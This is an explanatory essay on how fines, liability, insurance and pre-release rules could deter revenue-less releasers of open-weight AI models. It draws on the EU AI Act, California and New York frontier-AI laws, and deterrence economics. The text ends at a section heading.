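# Deterring AI model releasers who have no revenue to fine

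## Who releases models without revenue, and what fines can reach them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces usable text or images. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its maker. Large companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish weights, and so do university groups, charities, hobbyists and anonymous individuals. A releaser is any person or organization that publishes weights, whether they trained the model or only modified someone else's.

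Laws on advanced AI threaten developers mainly with fines, and were written with companies in mind. They scale the largest penalties to revenue, or impose the heaviest duties on developers above a revenue threshold. Many of those who release models have no revenue. Whether the law can deter them, and how if fines fail, depends first on who they are and which existing fines apply to them.

### How a release spreads

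Most releases are modifications of existing models, which take far less computing power than training a capable model from scratch. The organisation that trained the base model is the original developer, and anyone who modifies that model is a downstream developer, whether or not they publish the result. A downstream developer can publish a complete altered copy or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that users must load on top of the base model to change what it produces, such as the likeness it draws. Some altered copies are safeguard-stripped models, which no longer refuse harmful requests.

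Releasers usually upload their files to a model host, a website such as Hugging Face or Civitai that stores model files and distributes them to the public. Both of these hosts are companies with staff and an address, unlike many of their uploaders.

In an invented but ordinary case, a student modifies a published language model on a rented machine, uploads the files to a host with a licence, and posts the link on a forum. Within days other people have downloaded them. One compresses the model so that it runs on a laptop and uploads that version under her own account. Another blends the weights with those of a different model and publishes the result under a new name. A third charges for access to the model through a website. Then the student has second thoughts and deletes the page, or the host removes it after a complaint. The original link stops working, but nothing else changes. The copies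 on private drives have no connection back to the student, the compressed and blended versions are under other people's accounts, and anyone who kept the files can upload them again.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers and sells access can withdraw a model in an afternoon, whereas the student lost control of the model once someone had downloaded it. A later penalty can punish the student and warn others, but it cannot retrieve the model, so any deterrent has to influence the releaser before the upload.

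### Four kinds of releaser

Releasers without revenue differ in what they own, how easily an investigator can find them, which country's courts have power over them, and what they hope to gain, all of which matter to an enforcer.

| Releaser | Assets | Traceability | Jurisdiction | Usual motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | The university's budget and property; the group's own grants, mostly tied to set purposes | High: names on a paper and a staff page | The university's seat, often with co-authors abroad | Publication, citations, results that others can check |
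| Nonprofit | Donations, grants and donated computing time, with thin reserves | High: a public register and named officers | Country of registration, with volunteers elsewhere | Its mission, often a belief in openness |
| Named hobbyist | Savings, wages, a computer | Fair: a real name, or a handle that links to other accounts | Anywhere | Curiosity, standing among peers, small donations |
| Anonymous uploader | Unknown | Low: whatever account and connection records the host keeps | Unknown | Anything from privacy or dislike of content rules to profit or malice |

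These types overlap. Hobbyists found nonprofits, and a doctoral student may use a pseudonym to upload, in her own time, a model that her department would not put its name to. A university research group is "without revenue" only in the sense that it earns nothing from its model. The university itself may take in hundreds of millions a year from fees, grants and hospitals, and a regulator would normally pursue the university rather than the group. The nonprofit and the hobbyist have no such backer. The motives column matters because a fine scaled to turnover works partly by taking back what the offender earned, and none of the first three releasers acted mainly for money.

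### The European ceiling

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The EU AI Act's *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks them. It sets the ceiling as follows:

maximum fine = max(3% of worldwide annual turnover, EUR 15 million)

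For a firm with a turnover of EUR 10 billion, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or EUR 300 million, because that exceeds the fixed sum of EUR 15 million. The fixed sum is the nominal maximum for every provider with a turnover below EUR 500 million, including a hobbyist with none. It equals 15% of turnover for a company that takes in EUR 100 million and fifteen times turnover for one that takes in EUR 1 million.

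The formula does not exempt hobbyists, but some of their protection comes from the rest of the article. The Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. A fine of EUR 15 million for someone on an ordinary salary would be hard to defend under these rules. A fine of a few thousand euros might stand up to review and might well frighten a person of modest means, so the nominal ceiling is a poor guide to how much the article deters. A releaser may be unable to pay even a reduced fine, which is known as the judgment-proof problem and has its own literature.

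A fine is also hard to collect from a hobbyist outside the Union. The Act applies to providers who place models on the Union market wherever they are established, a rule that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces from Article 2. But courts commonly decline to enforce another government's public penalties, and a hobbyist abroad is unlikely to own anything inside the Union.

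According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026, along with powers to demand documents, obtain access to models and, in serious cases, request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. A recall request makes sense for a company that serves a model from its own machines, but the student in the example above could comply fully and other people would still have their copies.

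The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), but left Article 101 unchanged, along with Articles 53 and 54, which set the basic duties of model providers. It did amend Article 99, which covers AI systems and other operators. Certain fines for "small mid-cap" companies, those just above the small-business category, are now capped at a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, "whichever is lower". Small and medium-sized enterprises already had a similar rule in that article. Under such a rule, a business with no turnover would face a ceiling of zero. The amendments did not extend the rule to general-purpose models, so the EUR 15 million ceiling still applies to even the smallest provider.

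### Who counts as a provider

The Act's definition of a provider includes individuals as well as companies, and covers anyone who develops a model and places it on the market under their own name "whether for payment or free of charge". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's first upload to a public repository for download in the Union as placing it on the market. The provider is the developer who uploaded the model, not the company that runs the repository. When a consortium has a model built, the coordinator is usually the provider, so one university laboratory could be answerable for the work of scattered volunteers.

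The same definitions say that making a model available means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or unpaid, so non-commercial supply falls outside them. The Commission refers to its Blue Guide on product rules for the meaning of placing on the market, and the guide treats occasional supply by charities or hobbyists as, in principle, outside a business context. A hobbyist who uploads one model therefore has a good argument for being exempt, while a nonprofit that publishes a new model every few months has a weaker one. The Commission insists on deciding case by case.

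Many other releasers fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models because their models are too small. Under the European Commission's indicative criterion, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, the usual measure of computing power used) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data takes roughly that many operations. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation to leave out small academic releases. Its earlier examples had included several smaller models that academic groups and research nonprofits trained purely for research, and it decided that these were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

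### The open-source exemption and how a releaser loses it

Releasers who remain within the scope of the EU AI Act are exempt from three duties if their release is free and open-source: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to businesses that build on the model, and, for providers outside the Union, appointing an authorised representative within it. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. For this reason, Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, warns open-source developers against reading the exemptions as "blank cheques".

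The third lifted duty is to appoint a representative in the Union to whom the AI Office can write. A foreign hobbyist or nonprofit that qualifies for the exemption must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, but it doesn't need anyone in Europe to answer for it if it doesn't.

A releaser can lose the exemption in several ways, and some of them catch people who make no money:

- The licence is too narrow. It must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, so a "research only" or "non-commercial" licence disqualifies it. Proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses are allowed.
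- The releaser monetises the model, for example by charging commercial users while academics use it free, or by offering it only on the releaser's own site beside paid advertisements. Optional paid support does no harm.
- Access depends on handing over personal data for anything beyond the model's security.
- The weights, the architecture or the information on how to use the model are not public.
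- The model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations.

The first of these has an odd effect on universities. A cautious research group that forbids commercial use, perhaps to keep its model away from careless users, takes on more paperwork than a group that permits any use. The last matters most for safety, because a provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents whether or not the weights are open, but very few releasers without revenue can pay to train a model with 10^25 operations.

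### The one-third test

The European Commission uses a separate test for people who modify models that others trained, and almost none of them meet it. A downstream developer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

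If the original model took 10^24 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23. A graphics card that sustains 10^14 operations a second, which is fast for a home machine, would need more than a century to reach it. Even if the base model took only 10^23 operations, just enough to count as general-purpose, the card would need about ten and a half years. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 operations for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other.

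The exclusion is deliberate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that businesses making small changes "should not be unduly burdened". The guidelines state that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describe it as forward-looking. A modifier who passes the threshold has to document only the modification, unless the base model carried systemic risk, in which case the modifier takes on the full set of risk duties.

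This is sensible relief for small businesses, but it measures the wrong thing for filtering out dangerous releases. Computing power is a fair proxy for how much new ability a modification adds, but a modifier can remove safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original training effort, which the test was not designed to detect. The legal question is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could argue that a modification that used little computing power but sharply raised systemic risk made its author a provider. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice either. But the Commission has plainly told modifiers that they almost certainly do not count as providers, and a fine against a hobbyist who relied on that would start from a weak position.

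The Commission justifies placing risk duties on heavy modifiers partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee what such large changes will do. This implies that the original provider of a systemic-risk model should have foreseen the effects of smaller changes.

### California and New York

The two American state laws on frontier AI, described in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a thousand times the European threshold for a general-purpose model. The count includes operations used for later modifications, but a frontier developer is someone who trains such a model and uses, or intends to use, that much computing power, so a hobbyist who adjusts a finished frontier model does not qualify.

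Within that small group, both statutes define "large" frontier developers as those whose annual gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds USD 500 million. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. In both states, the deadline is 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

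California's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to USD 1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers. A nonprofit that trained a model using 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report, but would face no civil penalty under that provision if it failed to.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026; they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new maximum penalties as USD 1 million for a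 first violation and USD 3 million for later ones, down from USD 10 million and USD 30 million. Large developers that fail to file a disclosure statement with the state also risk USD 1,000 a day. For releasers without revenue, the new definition matters more than the smaller fines. The earlier bill applied to developers that had spent more than USD 100 million on computing power, which could in principle have included a laboratory funded by donations. The revenue test excludes that laboratory from the "large" class however much it spends.

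New York also excludes accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research. California has no such exclusion, and a big research university can exceed USD 500 million in annual revenue without selling any AI. If one trained a model at 10^26 operations, it could count as a large frontier developer under California's law but be exempt under New York's.

Legislators have considered basing fines on something other than income. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of computing power. Fines could reach 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. This would have given regulators a basis for fining a rich nonprofit, but the fine for a weekend's work on a rented machine would have been only a few dollars.

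### Who is left uncovered

Downstream developers are the largest group these laws don't cover. Almost everyone who publishes adapters or altered copies of models, including those that remove safeguards, falls below the one-third threshold in Europe and far below 10^26 operations in the two states. These laws impose no duties on them, so it makes no difference whether they have money or can be identified. Other laws may still apply, including the EU's new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent.

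European law partly covers university groups and nonprofits that train their own models. If a model took more than 10^23 operations to train and its release counts as commercial activity, they must at least have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Fines for breaching either duty can nominally reach EUR 15 million. The American state laws do not cover these groups below 10^26 operations. Of all releasers, they are the easiest for an enforcer to find.

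An anonymous uploader who trained a large enough model would still be a provider. Article 101 requires the Commission to send its preliminary findings to a provider before fining it, but in this case the Commission would have no one to send them to. Only the host of the upload would have a known address, and under the Commission's reading the host is not the provider.

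## Why fines fail against people who cannot pay

A fine may not deter an anonymous uploader who expects to stay hidden, or a named hobbyist who owns very little. Economists have studied both problems since the late 1960s, and the competing positions on how to deter releasers without revenue all draw on their work.

### The expected sanction

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Since they may escape conviction, they discount the penalty by the chance of suffering it. For a risk-neutral person, meaning someone who cares only about the average outcome, the calculation is:

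expected sanction = p × F

Here p is the probability that the authorities catch and fine the person, and F is the fine. A one-in-ten chance of a EUR 1,000 fine deters a risk-neutral person as much as a guaranteed fine of EUR 100.

Catching people requires police, prosecutors and courts, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker reasoned that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government can save money by catching fewer of them and raising the fine to match. Halving the chance of being caught and doubling the fine leaves the expected sanction unchanged. On this reasoning, an office with few investigators can compensate with a very high maximum fine, so long as offenders can pay it.

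Polinsky and Shavell's *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (1984) assumes that the state cannot collect more than an offender has. If people are risk-neutral and equally wealthy, the best fine is then their entire wealth. Once the fine is that high, a government that relies on fines can deter more people only by catching more offenders.

### A EUR 15 million fine against EUR 20,000 in savings

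Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000. If W is the wealth that a court can reach, the formula becomes:

expected sanction = p × min(F, W)

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, used the same expression for damages, with the harm in place of the fine.

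Suppose a hobbyist counts as a provider under the EU AI Act, has EUR 20,000 that a court could take, and faces a one-in-ten chance of a fine at the Act's fixed ceiling of EUR 15 million. A company that could pay in full would expect to lose EUR 1.5 million. The hobbyist expects to lose 0.1 × 20,000, or EUR 2,000. An anonymous uploader with the same savings might face a one-in-a-hundred chance, which brings the figure down to EUR 200. The probabilities are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them:

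| Fine | Expected sanction, named hobbyist (p = 0.1) | Expected sanction, anonymous uploader (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| EUR 10,000 | EUR 1,000 | EUR 100 |
| EUR 20,000 | EUR 2,000 | EUR 200 |
| EUR 15 million | EUR 2,000 | EUR 200 |
| EUR 30 million | EUR 2,000 | EUR 200 |

Savings are only a rough measure of W, because courts can sometimes take part of a person's future wages and people can sometimes shield assets from creditors. Many people are also risk-averse and would pay well over EUR 2,000 to escape a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. These factors change how much a fine deters, but raising it beyond what the person could ever pay still adds no deterrence.

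Low wealth also affects how carefully people act. Suppose the hobbyist could halve the chance of having to pay for a harm, from 10% to 5%, by putting EUR 1,500 worth of effort into testing. Under strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, testing saves only 5% of EUR 20,000, or EUR 1,000, so the hobbyist skips it. Under a negligence rule, where people pay only if they failed to take proper care, testing removes the whole expected loss of EUR 2,000, so it is worth the effort. Shavell proved that people start to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability, although those with very little take no care under either rule. A duty to test could therefore influence some releasers of modest means. It is less useful against someone who strips a model's safeguards on purpose, because no amount of testing makes that release careful.

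### What the releaser gains

The expected sanction deters only if it outweighs what the releaser gets from the release. If b is that benefit and c is the cost of preparing the files, including any care taken, a risk-neutral person releases the model when:

b > c + p × min(F, W)

When c is close to zero, the named hobbyist will release the model if doing so is worth more than EUR 2,000 to them, and the anonymous uploader will if it is worth more than EUR 200. Becker counted an offender's gain as "monetary plus psychic", so the benefit can include status among peers, belief in open technology and curiosity. A doctoral student who hopes that a well-known model will lead to a job could easily value the release at more than EUR 2,000, and a person who thinks that releasing models is a duty may not weigh it against money.

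A court cannot confiscate benefits such as fame. A company that earns and keeps EUR 5 million from a release has that much more to lose, but a hobbyist with EUR 20,000 still has only EUR 20,000 to lose, however famous the model becomes. A fine will mostly deter people who were only mildly interested in publishing, so those who still publish will tend to be the most committed, whether their motives are good or bad.

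A release that fines fail to deter is not always a mistake. In these models of deterrence, an act is worth allowing if its benefits exceed its expected harm, and much of the benefit of an open-weight model goes to other people who download it. The releaser ignores some of the harm but also receives only part of the benefit.

Scholars have often used "judgment-proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, though a judgment-proof person cannot pay and a disappearing defendant is never caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating the two terms in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters for releasers because a remedy that makes up for their lack of money may do nothing about a low chance of catching them.

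### Prison and other nonmonetary sanctions

Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argued that when the fine needed to deter someone exceeds their assets, no fine will be enough, which is a reason to threaten a nonmonetary sanction instead.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a person offends when the gain exceeds p × (fine + cost of prison), where p is the probability of punishment and the cost of prison is the sum the person would pay to avoid the sentence. If the hobbyist would pay EUR 50,000 to avoid a year in prison, adding a year to the largest collectable fine raises the expected sanction from EUR 2,000 to 0.1 × 70,000, or EUR 7,000. For the anonymous uploader, whose p is 0.01, the same fine and sentence give an expected sanction of EUR 700. Raising that to EUR 7,000 would take a sentence of more than thirteen years, which no court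 is likely to impose for uploading a file.

Prison also costs the state money for guards and buildings, and nobody gains what the prisoner loses, so Polinsky and Shavell concluded that a government should use fines as fully as possible before adding any prison time. Bans and suspensions cost the public far less. A researcher barred from a grant programme, or a hobbyist who loses an account with years of work and followers on it, suffers a loss whatever their bank balance. But losing an account deters only people who value it, and an anonymous uploader can often open another.

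### Rules that apply before release

Fines and damages come after a violation or a harm, but a safety rule can require steps before a model is released, such as testing it for dangerous abilities. Shavell lists direct regulation among the remedies for judgment-proof defendants because it does not depend on their having anything to lose later, as long as they must comply before they start. Acting before release suits open-weight models because nobody can recall them once they are published. An authority can also spot a missing test report more easily than it can trace a later crime to a particular model.

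The regulator has to know which precautions to require, which is hard in a field that changes every few months. It also needs a point at which it can stop anyone who has not complied, such as the licensing of a nuclear plant before it opens. A hobbyist can publish a model in minutes without asking anyone. If the only penalty for ignoring the rule is a fine, the expected sanction is again p × min(F, W). A host could check for compliance at upload, and a law could make the host answerable if it did not, which lawyers call gatekeeper liability.

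A government could also restrict an activity to people with enough assets to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell objects that this would exclude too many people. In one of his examples, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is about $100,000. Requiring assets of $2 million would shut out owners who would gladly pay the $100,000. In the 2005 article, Shavell showed that a minimum asset requirement is worthwhile only if the average gain from the activity is smaller than the expected harm from people who take no care. This condition seems unlikely to hold for most adapters, which do things like imitate a drawing style. It is more plausible for copies of very capable models with their safeguards removed, but an asset test applied only to those would be close to a ban.

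### Compulsory insurance

Insurance turns an unlikely loss that a person could never pay into a premium that they must pay now. Shavell describes someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person takes more of the expected harm into account when deciding whether to go ahead.

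Whether compulsory insurance makes people more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe their precautions and price them. If it can, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves the insured person $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance. If it can't, the person pays the same premium however careless they are and has less left to lose, so compulsory insurance can make them less careful than having none.

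In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes requiring AI developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. A developer could not deploy a system unless it found affordable coverage or raised enough capital to insure itself. For a company, the insurer would be a second, more cautious judge of the risk.

Someone who gives a model away is harder to insure. An insurer could read the test results before release, but the later risk depends on what strangers do with their copies, possibly for years. As Shavell points out, companies can borrow against future profits to pay a premium. A hobbyist would have to pay from savings, because the model will never earn anything. A university could probably buy the insurance, but requiring it would often amount to banning releases by hobbyists and small nonprofits, and anonymous uploaders would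 ignore the requirement.

Weil also proposes a way to charge for the risk of catastrophes whose damages no one could pay. Courts would add punitive damages when a system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a disaster. In Weil's example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss was $2 billion, so each victim would receive a further $20 million. These damages might deter a company worth many billions. They would not further deter the hobbyist, since the first victim's ordinary damages would already exceed everything the hobbyist owns.

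Weil accepts that liability has gaps for open models. A court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of one of its models. But it could not hold Meta liable if the release helped rival laboratories catch up and the added competition led another company to cut corners. Weil thinks harms of the second kind may warrant direct regulation of open-source releases.

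### Liability shared across an industry

The law can also hold someone richer liable for the harm. Shavell notes that this reduces risk if the additional party has assets at stake and can control what the original wrongdoer does. A university fits well because it has property and, as the researchers' employer, can insist on reviewing a model before they publish it. Hobbyists have no employer in this role.

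*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) extends the principle to a whole industry. Friedman argues that even the largest AI companies are judgment-proof against a big enough disaster, citing an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Under the proposal, if one frontier firm caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, all the other firms would have to cover the rest. A formula based on measures such as computing power, number of parameters and AI revenue would set each firm's share. The proposal is based on the American system of guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of a member that fails.

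Firms that might have to pay for one another's disasters would have a reason to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. But a firm might take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's main answer to this problem is an exhaustion threshold, under which the other firms pay nothing until the responsible firm has paid all it can.

The scheme relies on a small group of companies that know one another and can apply pressure. Hobbyists are too numerous and scattered for that. A hobbyist with no revenue and a single rented machine would owe almost nothing under the formula and would reach the exhaustion threshold after EUR 20,000, so the companies would pay nearly all of any large claim. Some American states have such funds for people injured by uninsured drivers. A similar fund for AI would compensate victims, which is a good reason to consider one, but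 it would not raise the hobbyist's expected sanction. Charging the fund to the original developers whose models people modify might make those developers more careful about what they publish, but that is a different policy from deterring the people who modify them.

### A formal model of openness penalties

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues studied how penalties change what AI developers release in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025). In their game, a "generalist" owns a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" may adapt it for a particular use. Before either moves, a regulator sets a threshold for what counts as open source and a penalty for models that fall short of it. The penalty represents the cost of losing legal exemptions like those in the EU AI Act.

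The players first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses a level of openness between 0 (closed) and 1 (every component public, with no restrictions on use), and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving the model. Openness makes the specialist's improvements cheaper and shifts the cost of running the model onto users. The generalist loses more in licence and subscription income from openness than it gains in reputation.

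The generalist opens the model only if the penalty for staying closed is at least:

θ × (lost revenue share + cost of opening the model − gain in reputation − savings on hosting)

where θ is the regulator's threshold and the terms in brackets are the amounts for a fully open model. A stricter definition of open source therefore needs a heavier penalty behind it. Qiu and colleagues find three kinds of outcome:

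- If the threshold is too strict for the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays, which leaves both players worse off and the model no more open. If both are very high, it withdraws the model altogether.
- If the original model is weak, a suitable penalty can benefit both players, because the generalist opens the model partway and the specialist improves it enough to increase the revenue they share.
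- If the original model is strong, regulation can at most move value from the generalist to the specialist, though it may also encourage the specialist to improve the model further.

One proposal is to vary penalties with features such as a model's performance, so that developers of strong models do not treat the penalties as a business expense.

These results describe companies choosing between selling access and publishing weights. The penalty falls on models that are not open enough, so a hobbyist who publishes everything under a free licence never pays it. Developers who do owe the penalty always pay it in full, because the game leaves out the possibility that they cannot afford it or escape detection. It also treats reputation as a fraction of revenue. The generalist in this game never releases a model that earns nobody anything, because doing so would only bring costs, yet hobbyists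 release such models all the time. Qiu and colleagues also treat openness as generally beneficial and acknowledge that a real regulator would have to weigh safety risks. Their game helps explain how the AI Act's open-source exemption might influence a company, but it was not designed to show what would stop a harmful release.

### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have found that doubling the probability of punishment (p) and doubling its severity (F) do not have the same effect in practice, although they do for a risk-neutral person in Becker's formula. Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*, Nagin reviewed scholarship going back to the 1960s,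 including five leading studies from the previous two decades, and found the evidence for certainty "far more convincing and consistent". The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, a US government summary of an earlier Nagin essay, adds that prison is not a very effective deterrent.

Becker could explain why offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity only by supposing that they enjoy risk. The National Institute of Justice offers a simpler reason, that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Doubling the maximum fine under Article 101 will not deter a hobbyist who has never heard of it. Limited wealth also makes larger fines ineffective. For someone who cannot pay more than EUR 20,000, raising the fine from that amount to EUR 15 million changes nothing, while raising the chance of a fine from 1% to 10% multiplies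 the expected sanction by ten.

Much of this research concerns street crime and policing, and it may not fully apply to people who upload files from home. Severity also matters, since a guaranteed fine of one euro would deter nobody. But for releasers whom an authority can identify, both the evidence and the arithmetic support smaller fines imposed more often. A fine of EUR 5,000 that reaches half of them produces an expected sanction of EUR 2,500, more than the EUR 2,000 from a one-in-ten chance of a EUR 15 million fine. The smaller fine is also easier to defend as proportionate, though the authority would need enough staff to pursue five times as many people.

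An authority may notice most public releases but rarely be able to identify anonymous uploaders, which keeps p, the chance that a violator faces action, low. If it notices 90% of violations, identifies the person responsible for 20% of those, and acts against half of the people it identifies, p is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 9%. Noticing every violation would raise p only to 10%, whereas identifying twice as many people would raise it to 18%.

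## The case for leaving small releasers alone and punishing misuse

If fines cannot deter a releaser who has no money, a government could instead pursue the people who do harm with the model. Defrauding a pensioner or breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whether or not the person used an open-weight model. Supporters of this approach point out that a student who published the model never met the fraudster and could not have stopped the fraud. They would leave the student alone, prosecute the fraudster and reserve special rules for the largest developers.

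### Responsibility follows control

Buytaert's *Responsibility follows control* (2026) sets out the principle behind this view, that each party's duties should match its control over a model. Buytaert, who founded the open-source website system Drupal, observes that the company behind a closed model keeps the weights, controls access and can change the service at any time. Open weights divide that control among several parties. Under Buytaert's proposal, model creators would answer for testing and the decision to release, and hosts for information about where a file came from and whether it is intact. Companies that build products would answer for what the model can reach and do, and users for deliberate misuse.

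Similarly, if a site owner uses Drupal to run a fraudulent website, the owner is responsible, not the Drupal project. The project is responsible for how it handles security flaws, because it controls that. Buytaert also compares AI to road safety, where carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

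The bar comparison favours the releaser, since a bartender can see that a customer is drunk but the student cannot see who downloads the model. The Drupal comparison is less helpful, because honest site owners want to install the fixes Drupal's security team publishes, while a fraudster has no reason to replace a working model with a safer one.

The principle does not excuse releasers altogether, either. The student chose whether to test the model, what to write about it and whether to upload it. Someone who removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result has also made a choice that nobody else controlled, although Buytaert's list has no separate entry for people who modify and republish models. The principle supports giving releasers modest duties before an upload, but not holding them liable for crimes that strangers later commit with the model.

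### Regulating large developers as entities

A law on AI can regulate models, uses or organisations. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating organisations. Under their proposal, rules for the most advanced AI would apply to a company as a whole once it is large enough, the way many financial rules apply to banks.

Critics of model-based rules object that these usually rely on the computing power used in training, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 but could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. Developers can also make a model more capable by giving it more time to work on each question, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

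Use-based regulation imposes duties based on how people use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions such as hiring. They read its definitions as broad enough that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Prosecuting misuse is much narrower, because it relies on existing offences such as identity fraud and imposes no duties on people who use AI lawfully.

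Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. Unlike the revenue tests in California and New York, it would cover a charity that spent that much and earned nothing. A hobbyist who spends $1,000 on a rented machine would be exempt. Sparing small developers leaves them free to experiment and lets regulators with few technical staff concentrate on the handful of companies at the frontier.

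They also argue that much of the risk at the frontier comes from a company's daily conduct, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its own models internally. They contrast banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight if the bank's processes fail, with drugs, which rarely become riskier because of what the maker does after shipping them. This contrast weakens the case for relying on entity-based rules alone for open weights. A published model resembles the shipped drug, since the releaser's later conduct hardly affects the copies.

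Someone can also want to spare small developers without favoring open weights. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports that Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has since called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist," arguing that they discourage investment in frontier models. Stout disagrees and would direct enforcement at conduct, such as fraudulent access to a company's models, because the company can see accounts, payments and patterns of use, which the releaser of a downloadable model cannot.

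### Different rules for different components

Developers can open each part of an AI system to a different degree, with different effects, though lawmakers often ask whether the system as a whole is open or closed. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, lists eight parts: computing power, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Open training data, for instance, allowed researchers to discover images of child sexual abuse in a widely used dataset. Publishing weights carries the most acute risk because nobody can take them back.

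Nobel and colleagues think American liability law currently rewards the wrong kind of openness. A developer who publishes powerful weights "as is" can argue that later harm was outside their control, and a victim may struggle to trace the harm to any one person. Publishing safety tests and operating logs, by contrast, gives future plaintiffs evidence of what the developer knew. Releasing weights, the hardest kind of release to reverse, may therefore carry the least legal risk.

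They want the law to penalise reckless distribution of high-risk components and to protect developers who disclose what others need to check a system. But they warn that individuals and small teams cannot afford to defend a lawsuit, even one they would win, so a broad liability rule could end community projects and leave the field to large companies. Their approach would not leave every small releaser alone. A university group that published its data, code and test results would have legal protection for doing so, but the weights of a dangerous model would need separate treatment.

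### The July 2026 industry letter
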